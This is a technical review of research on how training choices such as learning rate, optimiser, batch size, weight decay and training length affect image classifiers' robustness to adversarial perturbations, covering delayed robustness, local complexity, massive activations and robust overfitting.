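Zimmer and Karame explain the opposite effects through sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. A large learning rate limits how sharp the final solution can be. Suppose the loss along one direction in weight space is hθ²/2, where h is the curvature. With learning rate η, gradient descent without momentum multiplies θ by 1 − ηh at each step, so θ shrinks only if h is below 2/η. At η = 0.1 that limit is 20, and at η = 0.0001 it is 20,000. Earlier work they cite found that sharpness after full-batch gradient descent is roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate, and that the relation holds approximately for small batches. With a cosine schedule the limit rises as the learning rate falls, so the explanation holds only if the early large steps have a lasting effect.

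The next link is from sharpness to input smoothness, which is how slowly the loss gradient changes as the input changes. It comes from the way the first layer combines weights and inputs. If that layer is fully connected with weights W, it computes Wx, and an attacker's change δ adds Wδ to the result. Changing the weights by

ΔW = Wδxᵀ/‖x‖²

while leaving x alone adds exactly the same amount. Everything after the first layer receives the same values in both cases, so a loss that curves gently under every small weight change must also curve gently under small input changes. The largest curvature with respect to the input is at most s‖W‖²/‖x‖², where s is the sharpness of the loss on that example and ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch a vector.

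This is only an upper limit, and it depends on the size of W as well as on sharpness. If batch normalization follows the first layer, doubling W leaves the network's output unchanged but divides the sharpness with respect to W by four. Low sharpness alone therefore does not guarantee a smooth response to the input. Zimmer and Karame also measured input curvature directly on 100 CIFAR-10 images and found that it rose as the learning rate fell, which is better evidence than the argument from sharpness.

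Zimmer and Karame's result does not necessarily conflict with Benz and colleagues' finding that a high initial learning rate lowered LIGS by the end of training, because LIGS measures only the direction of the gradient, whereas curvature also depends on its length. Benz and colleagues' high rate of 0.5 is also above the range that Zimmer and Karame tested.

A smooth response makes query attacks harder because the attacker has to move further. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the input, σ the largest input curvature, and c the rise in loss needed to cause an error. Zimmer and Karame use an earlier result that the change must have an ℓ2 length of at least

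c/‖g‖ − 2σc²/‖g‖³

With c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 2, the minimum is 0.5 if σ is 0 and 0.25 if σ is 1. The formula isn't specific to queries, so if the explanation is right, a high learning rate should also help against an attacker with full access to the model.

How well a transfer attack works depends on how closely the substitute model's gradient matches the target's. In *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks*, Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2024) show that, for ℓ2 attacks, a step of length ε along the substitute's gradient raises the target's loss by approximately ε‖g‖ times the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, where g is the target's gradient. At a cosine of 0.25, the attack has about a quarter of the effect it would have with the target's own gradient. Zimmer and Karame compared a model trained at a learning rate of 0.1 with models trained at other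 rates, and found a median cosine of about 0.25 for high rates and close to 0 for the lowest ones.

They go further and argue that a less smooth target is harder to reach by transfer, but their own bound does not support this. The target's part of their upper bound on the chance of a successful transfer is

ξ / (ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − σε²)

where ξ is the target's average loss, ℓ its smallest loss for a wrong label, B a limit on its gradient's length and S the similarity between the two models' gradients. A larger curvature σ makes the denominator smaller and so raises the bound. A lower S reduces it. The formula therefore supports only the part of the explanation about gradient similarity.

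### An attacker with default settings

All ten of the attacker's models used the default training settings, so their learning rate matched that of a target trained at 0.1 but not one trained at 0.0001. The lower learning rate may protect against transfer attacks in general, or it may only make the target different from these ten models. An attacker who suspected a low learning rate could train the substitutes the same way. To distinguish these two explanations, researchers would need to train substitutes at several learning rates and use each set against every target. Zimmer and Karame do not report such a test.

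Their search over combinations of settings shows that a low learning rate is not necessary. The best single network they found used a learning rate of 0.13, slightly above the default, with a weight decay of about 0.00002 and a batch size of 1,024. It had 87% clean accuracy and robust accuracies of 51% under the transfer attack and 30% under the query attack. Its ratio of learning rate to batch size was about a sixth of the default, and its product of learning rate and weight decay was about an eighteenth of the default. The resulting weaker regularization might explain its robustness, but so might how far its settings were from the attacker's. Adversarial training was much more robust in the same comparison, with 69% accuracy under the transfer attack and 68% under the query attack, and had 86% clean accuracy.

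Zimmer and Karame report no white-box results, and probably none of their standard networks would do well at this budget. Ma, Pan and Farahmand ran white-box attacks on standard CIFAR-10 networks of a similar design in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (2023). At 4/255, half the budget, robust accuracy was below 1% with every optimiser they tried, with or without batch normalization. Robust accuracies of 26% or 48% at 8/255 are therefore probably due more to the attacker's limited knowledge than to a lack of nearby adversarial examples. They still matter to someone who expects only such attackers.

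### Earlier white-box tests of SGD settings

White-box evidence on SGD settings is older and comes from smaller budgets or simpler images. Zhewei Yao and colleagues found in 2018 that large batches give sharper and less robust networks. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Small vs Large Batch Training*, Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2019) tested whether the batch size itself was responsible. They kept the learning rate at 0.01 for every batch size in one set of runs, and in another raised it in proportion to batch size, from 0.01 at 64 to 0.16 at 1,024.

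They trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, without weight decay or learning-rate drops, and attacked them with FGSM and PGD. The attack budget was 0.3 on the first two datasets and 0.02, or about 5/255, on CIFAR-10. Clean and robust accuracy both stayed roughly constant when the learning rate grew with the batch size. Large batches mostly did harm when the learning rate did not grow with them.

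Increasing the batch size at a fixed learning rate also means less training, because over the same number of epochs, a run with batches of 1,024 takes a sixteenth as many steps as one with batches of 64. Part of the loss in robust accuracy may come from networks not learning to classify the unaltered images as well. The momentum results fit this explanation. At a fixed learning rate, momentum of up to 0.9 raised clean accuracy and usually robust accuracy too, but it had no consistent effect when the learning rate grew with the batch size.

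In Zimmer and Karame's results, robustness seems to depend on more than the ratio of learning rate to batch size. A learning rate of 0.1 with a batch size of 2,048 has the same ratio as about 0.006 with a batch size of 128. Robust accuracy under the transfer attack was 27% with the large batch at 0.1, but with the small batch it was 5% at a learning rate of 0.004 and 1% at 0.008.

Kamath and colleagues also found a counterexample to the sharpness explanation. When they trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST at a fixed learning rate, larger batches raised both its sharpness and its accuracy under FGSM and PGD. Low sharpness often accompanied higher robust accuracy in their experiments, but not reliably enough to rank networks by robustness without attacking them.

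Large learning rates may also affect robustness to spurious correlations, such as a link between a type of bird and its background that holds only in the training images. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that networks trained with large learning rates rely less on these correlations. They attribute this to confident errors on images that break the pattern, which come to dominate the loss. They did not test adversarial attacks.

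### SGD against Adam and RMSProp

Ma and colleagues compared SGD with Adam and RMSProp. RMSProp divides each gradient by the square root of a running average of its square but, unlike Adam, does not average the gradient itself. They used seven image datasets, with a small convolutional network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and an 18-layer ResNet for the others. They trained for 200 epochs and divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150.

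They tried a wide range of learning rates for each optimiser and kept the network with the best validation accuracy. On CIFAR-10 this gave starting rates of 0.2 for SGD, 0.0002 for Adam and 0.0005 for RMSProp. To isolate the optimiser's effect, they left out weight decay, batch normalization and, for SGD, momentum. They then measured accuracy under Gaussian noise and Croce and Hein's ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. The table gives results for one ℓ∞ budget per dataset, each averaged over three runs. Caltech101 contains photographs in 101 classes, and Imagenette has ten of ImageNet's classes.

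| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy, SGD / Adam / RMSProp | Robust accuracy, SGD / Adam / RMSProp |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.07 | 98.72% / 99.05% / 98.90% | 71.93% / 52.93% / 50.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.03 | 91.20% / 90.98% / 91.15% | 22.30% / 5.33% / 16.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 1/255 | 90.16% / 90.73% / 90.46% | 53.93% / 50.57% / 47.87% |
| CIFAR-100, 1/255 | 59.76% / 61.10% / 60.36% | 18.80% / 14.43% / 17.90% |
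| SVHN, 1/255 | 96.11% / 96.48% / 96.42% | 80.67% / 78.93% / 76.93% |
| Caltech101, 1/255 | 70.80% / 72.32% / 73.82% | 48.27% / 45.47% / 14.77% |
| Imagenette, 1/255 | 89.44% / 89.75% / 89.77% | 47.23% / 39.43% / 38.40% |

Clean accuracy was similar across optimisers, except on Caltech101, where RMSProp beat SGD by three points. SGD had the highest robust accuracy on every dataset in the table, by margins ranging from less than 1 point to more than 33. In a few results outside the table, another optimiser did better. On CIFAR-100, for example, RMSProp scored 28.90% and SGD 28.47% under the weakest ℓ2 attack.

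SGD's advantage on CIFAR-10 at 1/255 was larger with batch normalization. Robust accuracy was 48.64% for SGD and 37.70% for both alternatives, though the networks trained with SGD were a little over 1 point less accurate on clean images. SGD also had an advantage in a network that classifies spoken words. Ma and colleagues saw the same ordering in a vision transformer, but they retrained only its final classifier, and robust accuracy at 1/255 was between 0.7% and 1.3%, too low to add much evidence.

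Adding momentum of 0.9 to SGD did not change the general pattern, but it raised robust accuracy at 1/255 by 9 points on Imagenette and lowered it by 4 points on Caltech101. A comparison between SGD and Adam on a single dataset could therefore depend on whether SGD used momentum.

The earlier *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) found more mixed results. It scored optimisers by the normalised area under the curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget. For standard training on CIFAR-10, SGD with momentum scored highest against ℓ∞ attacks (0.06), but plain SGD scored lowest (0.02), below RMSProp (0.05) and Adam (0.04). Against ℓ2 attacks, AdaGrad scored highest (0.19) and SGD with momentum lowest (0.15). With adversarial training, robustness depended less on the optimiser.

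Ma and colleagues compared the optimisers on seven datasets with repeated runs, so their evidence for an advantage of SGD outweighs Adam's slightly higher LIGS in Benz and colleagues' curves. The 2019 results suggest that this advantage may not hold under every attack and training recipe.

### Frequencies that the label does not depend on

Ma and colleagues explain the difference in terms of frequencies. An image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies describe broad changes in brightness and high frequencies describe fine detail. When they removed more than half of these patterns from the training images, either the weakest or those with the highest frequencies, accuracy on ordinary test images hardly fell. A network can therefore fit the labels without the removed patterns, so the training loss does little to determine how it responds to them.

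They tested this idea by adding noise to test images in one of ten frequency bands at a time, with the same total amount of noise in each. Noise in the lowest band lowered accuracy by a similar amount for all three optimisers. Noise in higher bands lowered accuracy much more for networks trained with Adam or RMSProp than for those trained with SGD. This links the difference to higher frequencies but does not show why the optimiser has this effect.

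Ma and colleagues analysed linear models trained with gradient descent and with sign gradient descent, a simplified version of Adam and RMSProp. Sign gradient descent keeps only the sign of each gradient value, so every weight moves by the same amount.

A two-pixel example shows how gradient descent and sign gradient descent can produce models that differ in robustness. Suppose every training image has the form (2a, a) and the correct output is 5a, so any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fit perfectly. The gradient always points along (2, 1), so gradient descent starting from zero ends at w = (2, 1). Sign gradient descent changes both weights equally and ends near (1.67, 1.67). Both models fit the training images perfectly, but if an attacker moves an image along (1, −2), a direction in which the training images never vary, only the output of the model trained with sign gradient descent changes.

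For a linear model that fits perfectly, Ma and colleagues show that the average loss under the worst ℓ2 change of size ε is ε²‖w‖₂²/2. In the two-pixel example, ‖w‖₂² is 5 for gradient descent and about 5.56 for sign gradient descent, so the worst-case loss is 11% higher. In their own simulation with three frequencies, it was about 15% higher.

Gradient descent does not remove unneeded weights either. If the starting weights respond to a frequency that is absent from the training data, the gradient for that response is zero, so gradient descent leaves it unchanged. Weight decay would shrink it, but Ma and colleagues turned weight decay off. SGD's advantage might therefore be smaller in ordinary training with weight decay, but they did not test this.

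To extend the argument to deep networks, they calculated the most that each layer can amplify a change in its input and multiplied these values. The product is an upper limit on how much the whole network can amplify a change. SGD had the lowest limit on all seven datasets, but larger differences in the limit did not consistently go with larger differences in robustness. On CIFAR-100, the limit was 40.4 for SGD, 41.9 for Adam and 41.7 for RMSProp, yet SGD's accuracy averaged over the three kinds of perturbation was 8 to 10 points higher. On CIFAR-10, the limit was 37.8 for RMSProp and 28.7 for Adam, but their average accuracies differed by only about 1 point. These limits are loose, so they are weak evidence that larger weights cause the lower robustness.

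### Mixing optimisers and choosing one

Zimmer and Karame cite an earlier study by Andreina and colleagues for the claim that optimiser, learning-rate schedule and architecture have little effect on robustness. Andreina and colleagues studied a different question, so this claim need not conflict with the large differences between SGD and Adam.

Andreina and colleagues built ensembles of three, five or seven networks and averaged their predicted probabilities. They either gave every network in an ensemble the same optimiser or picked each network's optimiser at random from a list of nine. They varied architecture and schedule in the same way, then ran transfer attacks with a budget of 8/255 and used a regression to estimate the effect of each kind of variety.

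On CIFAR-10, mixing optimisers within an ensemble changed robust accuracy by an estimated −0.1 points, mixing architectures by +0.8 and mixing schedules by −0.9. None of these estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero. They measure the effect of variety, so they do not show whether one optimiser gives more robust networks than another. The single-optimiser ensembles came from five starting configurations, three with forms of SGD and two with Adam or its variant NAdam. If SGD gave more robust networks than Adam, averaging over these configurations would hide the difference, and mixing the two could still have little effect.

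In the same regression, the estimated gain from tuning learning rate, momentum and weight decay independently was 34.5 points. This estimate should also be read with caution, because the networks in the baseline ensembles trained on all the data, while the tuned ones trained on separate parts of it. Zimmer and Karame later found that splitting the data can itself raise robust accuracy. With seven networks at the default settings, robust accuracy under the transfer attack was 0% when each trained on the full dataset and 63% when each trained on a separate seventh. With three networks, the figures were 0% and 7%. On Fashion-MNIST, Andreina and colleagues estimated the effect of tuning at 0.3 points, which was not distinguishable from zero.

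## Standard training continued long after accuracy levels off

Robustness tends to fall during standard training of ordinary length, but it may rise again if training continues. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 without batch normalization. The network began to resist PGD after about 10,000 steps, and by 200,000 steps its robust accuracy was almost as high as its clean accuracy. At a batch size of 128, these would be about 26 and 510 epochs, so the rise could start within an ordinary run and finish long after one would normally end.

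They call this delayed robustness and treat it as a form of grokking, in which test accuracy rises long after a network has fitted its training data. The ResNet18's clean test accuracy had already levelled off, so the continuing change in the network was visible only under adversarial attack.

Humayun and colleagues also found delayed robustness in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a ResNet18 trained on Imagenette, and a small language model trained on Shakespeare's text. For the language model, they perturbed the numbers that represent each character. Their simplest case is a four-layer fully connected network with 200 units per layer, trained on 1,000 MNIST images in batches of 200. It also began to resist attacks after about 10,000 steps, which is 2,000 epochs for a dataset this small.

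### Local complexity

Humayun and colleagues explain delayed robustness by how a ReLU network divides its input space into regions. Within each region, no unit switches on or off, so the network computes a single linear function, Ax + b. The borders between regions are the inputs where a unit's value before activation is zero. Local complexity estimates how many borders pass close to a given input.

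Humayun and colleagues measure local complexity around an input by choosing P random directions at right angles to each other and moving a distance r from the input both ways along each one. They pass the resulting 2P points through the network and count, across all layers, the units whose value before activation is positive at some points and negative at others. By default P is 25 and r is 0.005, and they average the count over about 1,000 images.

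For example, with the input (0.5, 0.3), two directions along the axes and r = 0.1, the four points are (0.6, 0.3), (0.4, 0.3), (0.5, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.2). A unit that computes x₁ − x₂ − 0.25 has the values 0.05, −0.15, −0.15 and 0.05, so its border passes between the points and it adds 1 to the count. A unit that computes x₁ + x₂ − 0.2 is positive at all four points and adds nothing.

The count is approximate in deeper layers because earlier layers distort the arrangement of the points. Humayun and colleagues compared it with an exact count of linear regions in a three-layer network on MNIST, and the two counts changed similarly over training.

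A low count does not guarantee robustness. A linear classifier has no borders, so its local complexity is zero, yet it can be very easy to fool. The count also covers a much smaller neighbourhood than an attack does. An ℓ∞ attack that changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.03 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7, over 300 times the default r.

### A fall, a rise and a second fall

Local complexity usually falls at the start of training, then rises around both training and test images, generally until the network fits the training data. Later it falls again, and this second fall came before the rise in robust accuracy in all of Humayun and colleagues' experiments. The first fall is hard to see in narrow networks, and it was absent when Humayun and colleagues multiplied the starting weights of an MNIST network by eight.

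They call the second fall "region migration", because the borders appear to move away from the images and gather near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. They checked this by drawing the exact borders on flat slices through the input space of an MNIST network. After about 95,000 steps, two slices near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions. Two slices of equal area further away contained about 33,000 each.

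With fewer borders around an image, the network's slope changes less as an attacker perturbs the image. Humayun and colleagues argue that this makes the network robust, but they don't know why the borders migrate so late. In the MNIST network with large starting weights, robustness rose and fell repeatedly as the borders rearranged.

### Settings that move the onset

Humayun and colleagues summarise how several settings affect the onset of delayed robustness:

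| Setting | Change | Network and data | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 20 to 2,000 units | Fully connected, MNIST | Earlier |
| Width | 16 to 64 filters | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Earlier |
| Depth | 2 to 6 layers | Fully connected, MNIST | Earlier |
| Depth | 6 to 12 layers | Language model, Shakespeare | Earlier |
| Batch size | 64 to 512 | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Earlier |
| Training images | 1,000 to 60,000 | Fully connected, MNIST | Earlier |
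| Images with random labels | 1,000 to 60,000 | Fully connected, MNIST | Later |
| Batch normalization | Added | ResNet18 and a convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Much later or never |
| Weight decay | 0 to 1 | Fully connected, MNIST | Later |

The supporting plots for width and depth in the MNIST networks show local complexity, not robust accuracy. Region migration starts earlier in larger networks, but this is weaker evidence than an earlier rise in accuracy under attack would be. An earlier start also does not mean that a wider or deeper network ends up more robust.

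The batch-size result depends on whether one measures training time in steps or epochs. Over the same number of steps, a network with a batch size of 512 processes eight times as many images as one with a batch size of 64. If the larger batch brought the onset of delayed robustness forward from 10,000 steps to 5,000, the network would still have processed four times as many images before onset as the one with the smaller batch. A designer who trains for a fixed number of epochs might therefore see delayed robustness later with large batches.

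Humayun and colleagues found that local complexity rose and fell in much the same way with GELU as with ReLU, both in fully connected networks on MNIST and in a transformer that learned modular addition. The Shakespeare model also uses GELU, and its robust accuracy rose late. GELU has no sharp borders, so local complexity in these networks only reflects where a unit's value before activation changes sign.

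Batch normalization has the clearest effect. Subtracting the batch average places each unit's border through the middle of the data, where its average squared distance to the data is the smallest possible for a border with that orientation. The learned shift can move the border away again, but in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, batch normalization kept local complexity higher and the late rise in robust accuracy did not appear. In a ResNet18 with batch normalization on ImageNet, local complexity rose throughout training. Most image networks used in practice have batch normalization, so they may never show delayed robustness.

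### Conflicting results for weight decay

Humayun and colleagues give inconsistent accounts of weight decay's effect. In their summary table, they cite a figure as showing that it delays the onset in a fully connected network on MNIST. In the main text, they describe the same figure as showing a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, although its caption names MNIST. There they write that weight decay can delay or hasten region migration, depending on its strength. In the appendix, they also describe the CIFAR-10 network, but write that increasing weight decay delays or removes the second fall in local complexity.

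According to the appendix, strong weight decay also shortens the rise in local complexity and lowers its peak. After a smaller rise, local complexity has less room to fall, so a missing second fall does not necessarily mean a less robust network. All these descriptions concern local complexity and do not show how weight decay affects robust accuracy.

Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, found the opposite effect on timing, with the late drop in local complexity coming earlier at higher weight decay. The final value was also usually lower. They used Adam to train a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units on part of MNIST. They also derived an informal upper bound on local complexity late in training. The bound grows with log(1/λ), so it falls as the weight decay λ increases. Across their runs, this quantity explained about 70%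 of the variation in final local complexity.

Delayed robustness does not require weight decay, since Humayun and colleagues used none in their main experiments outside MNIST. Whether weight decay makes robustness appear earlier or later probably depends on the network and the strength of the decay, and there is too little evidence to recommend a value.

### Massive activations

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible mechanism for region migration involving massive activations, a few values inside a network that grow orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Researchers first described them in large language models. Fahradyan and colleagues also found them in a fully connected network with shortcut connections on MNIST, a ResNet18 and a small vision transformer (ViT Tiny) on CIFAR-10,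 and a larger vision transformer on Imagenette. In each case they emerged as local complexity fell and robust accuracy rose.

The argument uses the distance from a layer's input x to a unit's border, which is |w·x + b|/‖w‖ for a unit with weights w and bias b. Suppose one entry xₖ is so large that all the others together have a length below η|xₖ|, for some η less than 1. The other entries can then cancel only part of what xₖ contributes to w·x. If w₋ₖ stands for the unit's other weights and |wₖ| is larger than η‖w₋ₖ‖, the distance is greater than δ whenever

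|xₖ| > (δ‖w‖ + |b|) / (|wₖ| − η‖w₋ₖ‖)

With w = (0.6, 0.8), b = 0 and η = 0.1, a first entry of about 1.9 guarantees a distance of at least 1 from the border, and an entry of about 19 guarantees at least 10. Shortcut connections carry the large value forward, so it can push the borders away in later layers too. In a network without shortcut connections, massive activations appeared in the first layer and then faded.

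These distances are measured inside the network, but an attacker changes the image. If a layer multiplied all its outputs by ten, the next layer's borders could be ten times as far away, but the effect of the attacker's change would also be ten times as large. Fahradyan and colleagues' theorem for a whole network accounts for this growth in later layers, but it starts at the layer where the massive activation appears, so it does not limit how much a small change to the image can grow before then. The theorem also leaves out attention and normalization layers, which the transformers in the study use.

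To test whether massive activations cause the effect, Fahradyan and colleagues zeroed the largest activations in trained models and, for comparison, the same number of random ones. They measured consistency, the share of predictions, correct or not, that an attack leaves unchanged. GPT here is a small language model trained on Shakespeare, and Pythia 160M is a public language model with 160 million weights. Each cell gives the results with nothing zeroed, the largest activations zeroed and random activations zeroed.

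| Model and number zeroed | Clean accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny, 4 | 71.88% / 59.38% / 71.72% | 39.84% / 21.88% / 38.75% | 47.55 / 61.97 / 47.20 |
| GPT, 4 | 63.48% / 25.98% / 63.67% | 59.38% / 1.95% / 57.30% | 11.65 / 43.09 / 11.62 |
| Pythia 160M, 6 | 41.21% / 21.09% / 40.55% | 6.64% / 0.98% / 6.05% | 2,483 / 3,256 / 2,518 |

Zeroing the largest activations raised local complexity in all three models, which supports the proposed link with region migration. The link with robustness is less certain because zeroing them also damaged the models. ViT Tiny lost 12.5 points of clean accuracy, and a damaged model may make less confident predictions that are easier to change. Random activations are a weak control because zeroing them removes very little. A better comparison would set the largest activations to their average value. Fahradyan and colleagues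 cite earlier work on language models in which this barely affected performance.

The transformers in the study kept layer normalization and still became more robust late in training, so normalization in general does not seem to prevent delayed robustness, even if batch normalization does.

### Flat gradients and small budgets

The main objection to delayed robustness is that long training may make PGD fail without making the network more robust. Once a network fits its training data, it can keep lowering the cross-entropy loss by scaling up its output scores without changing any predictions. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* reports that gradients in grokking experiments without regularization point largely in the direction of this scaling. If the scores grow enough, PGD fails because of the rounding that Croce and Hein identified. The risk is greatest in runs without weight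 decay to limit the size of the weights, such as the CIFAR-10 runs.

Region migration could cause a similar failure even without rounding. For example, two classifiers could each take a single input x and predict +1 when x is positive. The first has a score of x. The second has a score of 20x between −0.05 and 0.05 and a constant score of +1 or −1 outside that range, so all its borders are next to the decision boundary. At x = 0.5, both withstand any change smaller than 0.5. An attacker with a budget of 0.6 can fool both, but PGD starting at 0.5 succeeds only on the first, because the second has a gradient of zero there. Moving the borders away from an image makes it harder for PGD to find the decision boundary, but does not necessarily move the decision boundary further away.

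The size of the reported effect is another reason for caution. Humayun and colleagues used PGD budgets from 0.03 to 0.20, or about 8/255 to 51/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. At 8/255, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network lost nearly half its accuracy. If a network from standard training kept almost all of its accuracy at a similar budget, it would be far more robust than one trained to resist attacks.

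The attack was also fairly weak. Outside MNIST, it took 10 steps of 0.0156, which can move a value by at most 0.156 from where it starts. Unless the attack started from a random point, it could not use the full budgets of 0.16 and 0.20. On MNIST it took 100 steps, so this criticism applies less to those results.

Ma and colleagues' results also cast doubt on large gains on CIFAR-10. Even their networks without batch normalization had robust accuracy below 1% at 4/255 after 200 epochs, or about 78,000 steps at a batch size of 128. Humayun and colleagues saw robustness begin after 10,000 steps. The comparison is not exact, because Ma and colleagues' learning-rate drops may have slowed any later change.

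Fahradyan and colleagues used AutoAttack to rule out failures of PGD, and say that the 2024 study by Humayun and colleagues relied only on PGD. But that study also shows accuracy under AutoAttack rising late in training in one experiment, so it seems unlikely that the whole effect comes from PGD failing.

Fahradyan and colleagues used a budget of 0.0025 for colour images, a twelfth of the smallest budget in the 2024 study and an eightieth of the largest. This is less than one colour step, so an attacker could not change an image stored in the usual format without exceeding it. On MNIST they used 0.03. They also used a weaker version of AutoAttack, with 10 steps instead of the usual 100 for the gradient attacks and 2,000 queries instead of 5,000 for Square Attack.

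Ordinary training can already give considerable robustness at such small budgets. Ma and colleagues' networks had robust accuracies of about 50% or more on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, at larger budgets than Fahradyan and colleagues used. The 2026 results are good evidence that robustness to very small changes can increase late in training, but they do not confirm the large gains that Humayun and colleagues found with PGD. To test those gains, researchers would need to run the full AutoAttack at 8/255 on a ResNet18 trained for 200,000 steps.

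### Other attempts to reproduce the effect

Patel and Montúfar reproduced the late rise in robust accuracy on MNIST, using four-layer networks with 200 units per layer and 1,000 training images. The rise appeared together with a drop in local complexity, whether the initial weights were the standard size or two or three times as large. They found similar trends in fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, but this evidence is limited because such networks perform poorly on colour photographs.

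The theory connects local complexity to the average length of the output's gradient with respect to the input. Low local complexity keeps this average small if the later layers do not amplify changes too much. In practice, this amplification sometimes grew, and with standard starting weights the average gradient could rise late in training even as local complexity fell and robust accuracy improved. Smaller gradients therefore cannot fully explain the improvement.

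Tan and Huang (2023) reported earlier evidence of a late improvement in robustness to random noise. In *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, they added Gaussian noise to the training inputs of networks for MNIST and modular addition and measured how much the outputs changed. The change shrank after training accuracy reached 100%. Networks withstand random noise much more easily than adversarial attacks, so this result is consistent with delayed robustness but does not establish it.

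The clearest negative result is in *GrokAlign* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2025), which Thomas Walker wrote with the team behind the 2024 study. They trained a convolutional network without batch normalization on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images for 36,000 steps, or 9,000 epochs, with a batch size of 256 and a weight decay of 0.001. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 declined during training. It improved only when they added a penalty on the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs.

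In this test, which used a stronger attack at a budget large enough to matter, long training with weight decay did not make the network robust. This does not directly refute the ResNet18 result, because the network was different, the loss was squared error, and Humayun and colleagues had found that small training sets delay the onset.

Walker and colleagues did find late robustness on artificial data, where each input has 40,000 values but only the first two determine the label. They trained a two-layer network on 400 such inputs and tested it with random noise in the other 39,998 values. With weight decay alone, the network first fitted the training data, then learned to classify new inputs, and only later became robust to the noise. With the Jacobian penalty, it became robust much sooner. They argue that weight decay limits the slopes only indirectly, so the slopes grow early in training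 and shrink once the network has fitted the data.

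## Adversarial training: learning-rate drops and weight decay

Training for long enough sometimes makes a network more robust in standard training, but in adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images usually peaks partway through a long run and then falls. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) called this robust overfitting and linked it to the first learning-rate drop. Weight decay affects how soon the decline begins and how high robust accuracy peaks.

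### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, attacking the training images with 10 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The learning rate started at 0.1 and dropped tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first drop, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. Over the same period, clean accuracy rose slightly, from 86.1% to 86.6%.

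They found the same decline on other datasets:

| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, average of last five epochs |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The size of the loss in robust accuracy is least certain for ImageNet. Rice and colleagues continued training a published ImageNet model instead of training their own, and its robust accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 points over the last five epochs. On CIFAR-10, the loss was smaller under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 128/255, with robust accuracy falling from 71.6% to 68.9%.

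Robust accuracy can start to fall without a drop in the learning rate. On SVHN, it started to fall before the first drop, after only nine epochs in the ℓ2 run. The SVHN runs started at a learning rate of 0.01, which the CIFAR-10 run reached only after its first drop, so a low learning rate seems to matter more than the drop itself.

Robust overfitting is different from catastrophic overfitting, which can occur when the training attack has only one step. A network that overfits catastrophically resists the single-step attack but fails against PGD, even on its training images.

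### Learning-rate schedules

Rice and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five learning-rate schedules and found robust overfitting with all of them, so smoother schedules did not prevent it. The usual schedule had two tenfold drops. The other four lowered the rate in ten small steps over 500 epochs, linearly between epochs 100 and 150, along a cosine curve, or in a cycle that rose to 0.2 and then fell to zero. All four had lower peak robust accuracy than the usual schedule.

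The size of the drop also affects the best robust accuracy, which was 54.0% when the rate fell from 0.1 to 0.006 at epoch 100, 53.3% when it fell to 0.01, and 50.7% when it fell to 0.05. Starting at 0.5 instead of 0.1 lowered the best robust accuracy to 49.0%.

Larger learning-rate drops lead to a steeper decline in robust accuracy afterwards. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, cut the learning rate at epoch 100 by factors of up to 20 and found that robust overfitting grew with the factor. Without a cut, robust accuracy stayed roughly level until the end of training. When they moved the cut to other epochs, the decline moved with it.

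They also tested whether the lower rate lets the network memorise attacked images. They took attacked training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60 and retested it on them from epoch 150 onwards. The network classified most of them correctly after a learning-rate drop, but fewer than 25% without one. This could explain both the short gain and the later decline. At a lower rate, the network can fit finer patterns, some of which help on new images, but as training continues it increasingly fits patterns peculiar to the training images.

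Robust overfitting can occur even at a constant learning rate. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, trained Wide ResNets of several widths at a fixed rate for far longer than usual. In a WRN-28-5, robust test error fell, rose, and then fell again after about 1,000 epochs. A medium-sized network showed only the fall and rise, and a small one improved throughout. Dong and colleagues therefore regard robust overfitting as the early part of double descent, in which test error falls a second time as training continues. Rice and colleagues had treated the two as separate phenomena, but their runs were too short to show a second fall. Stopping near the first minimum in robust test error takes much less compute than training for five times as long in the hope of a second fall.

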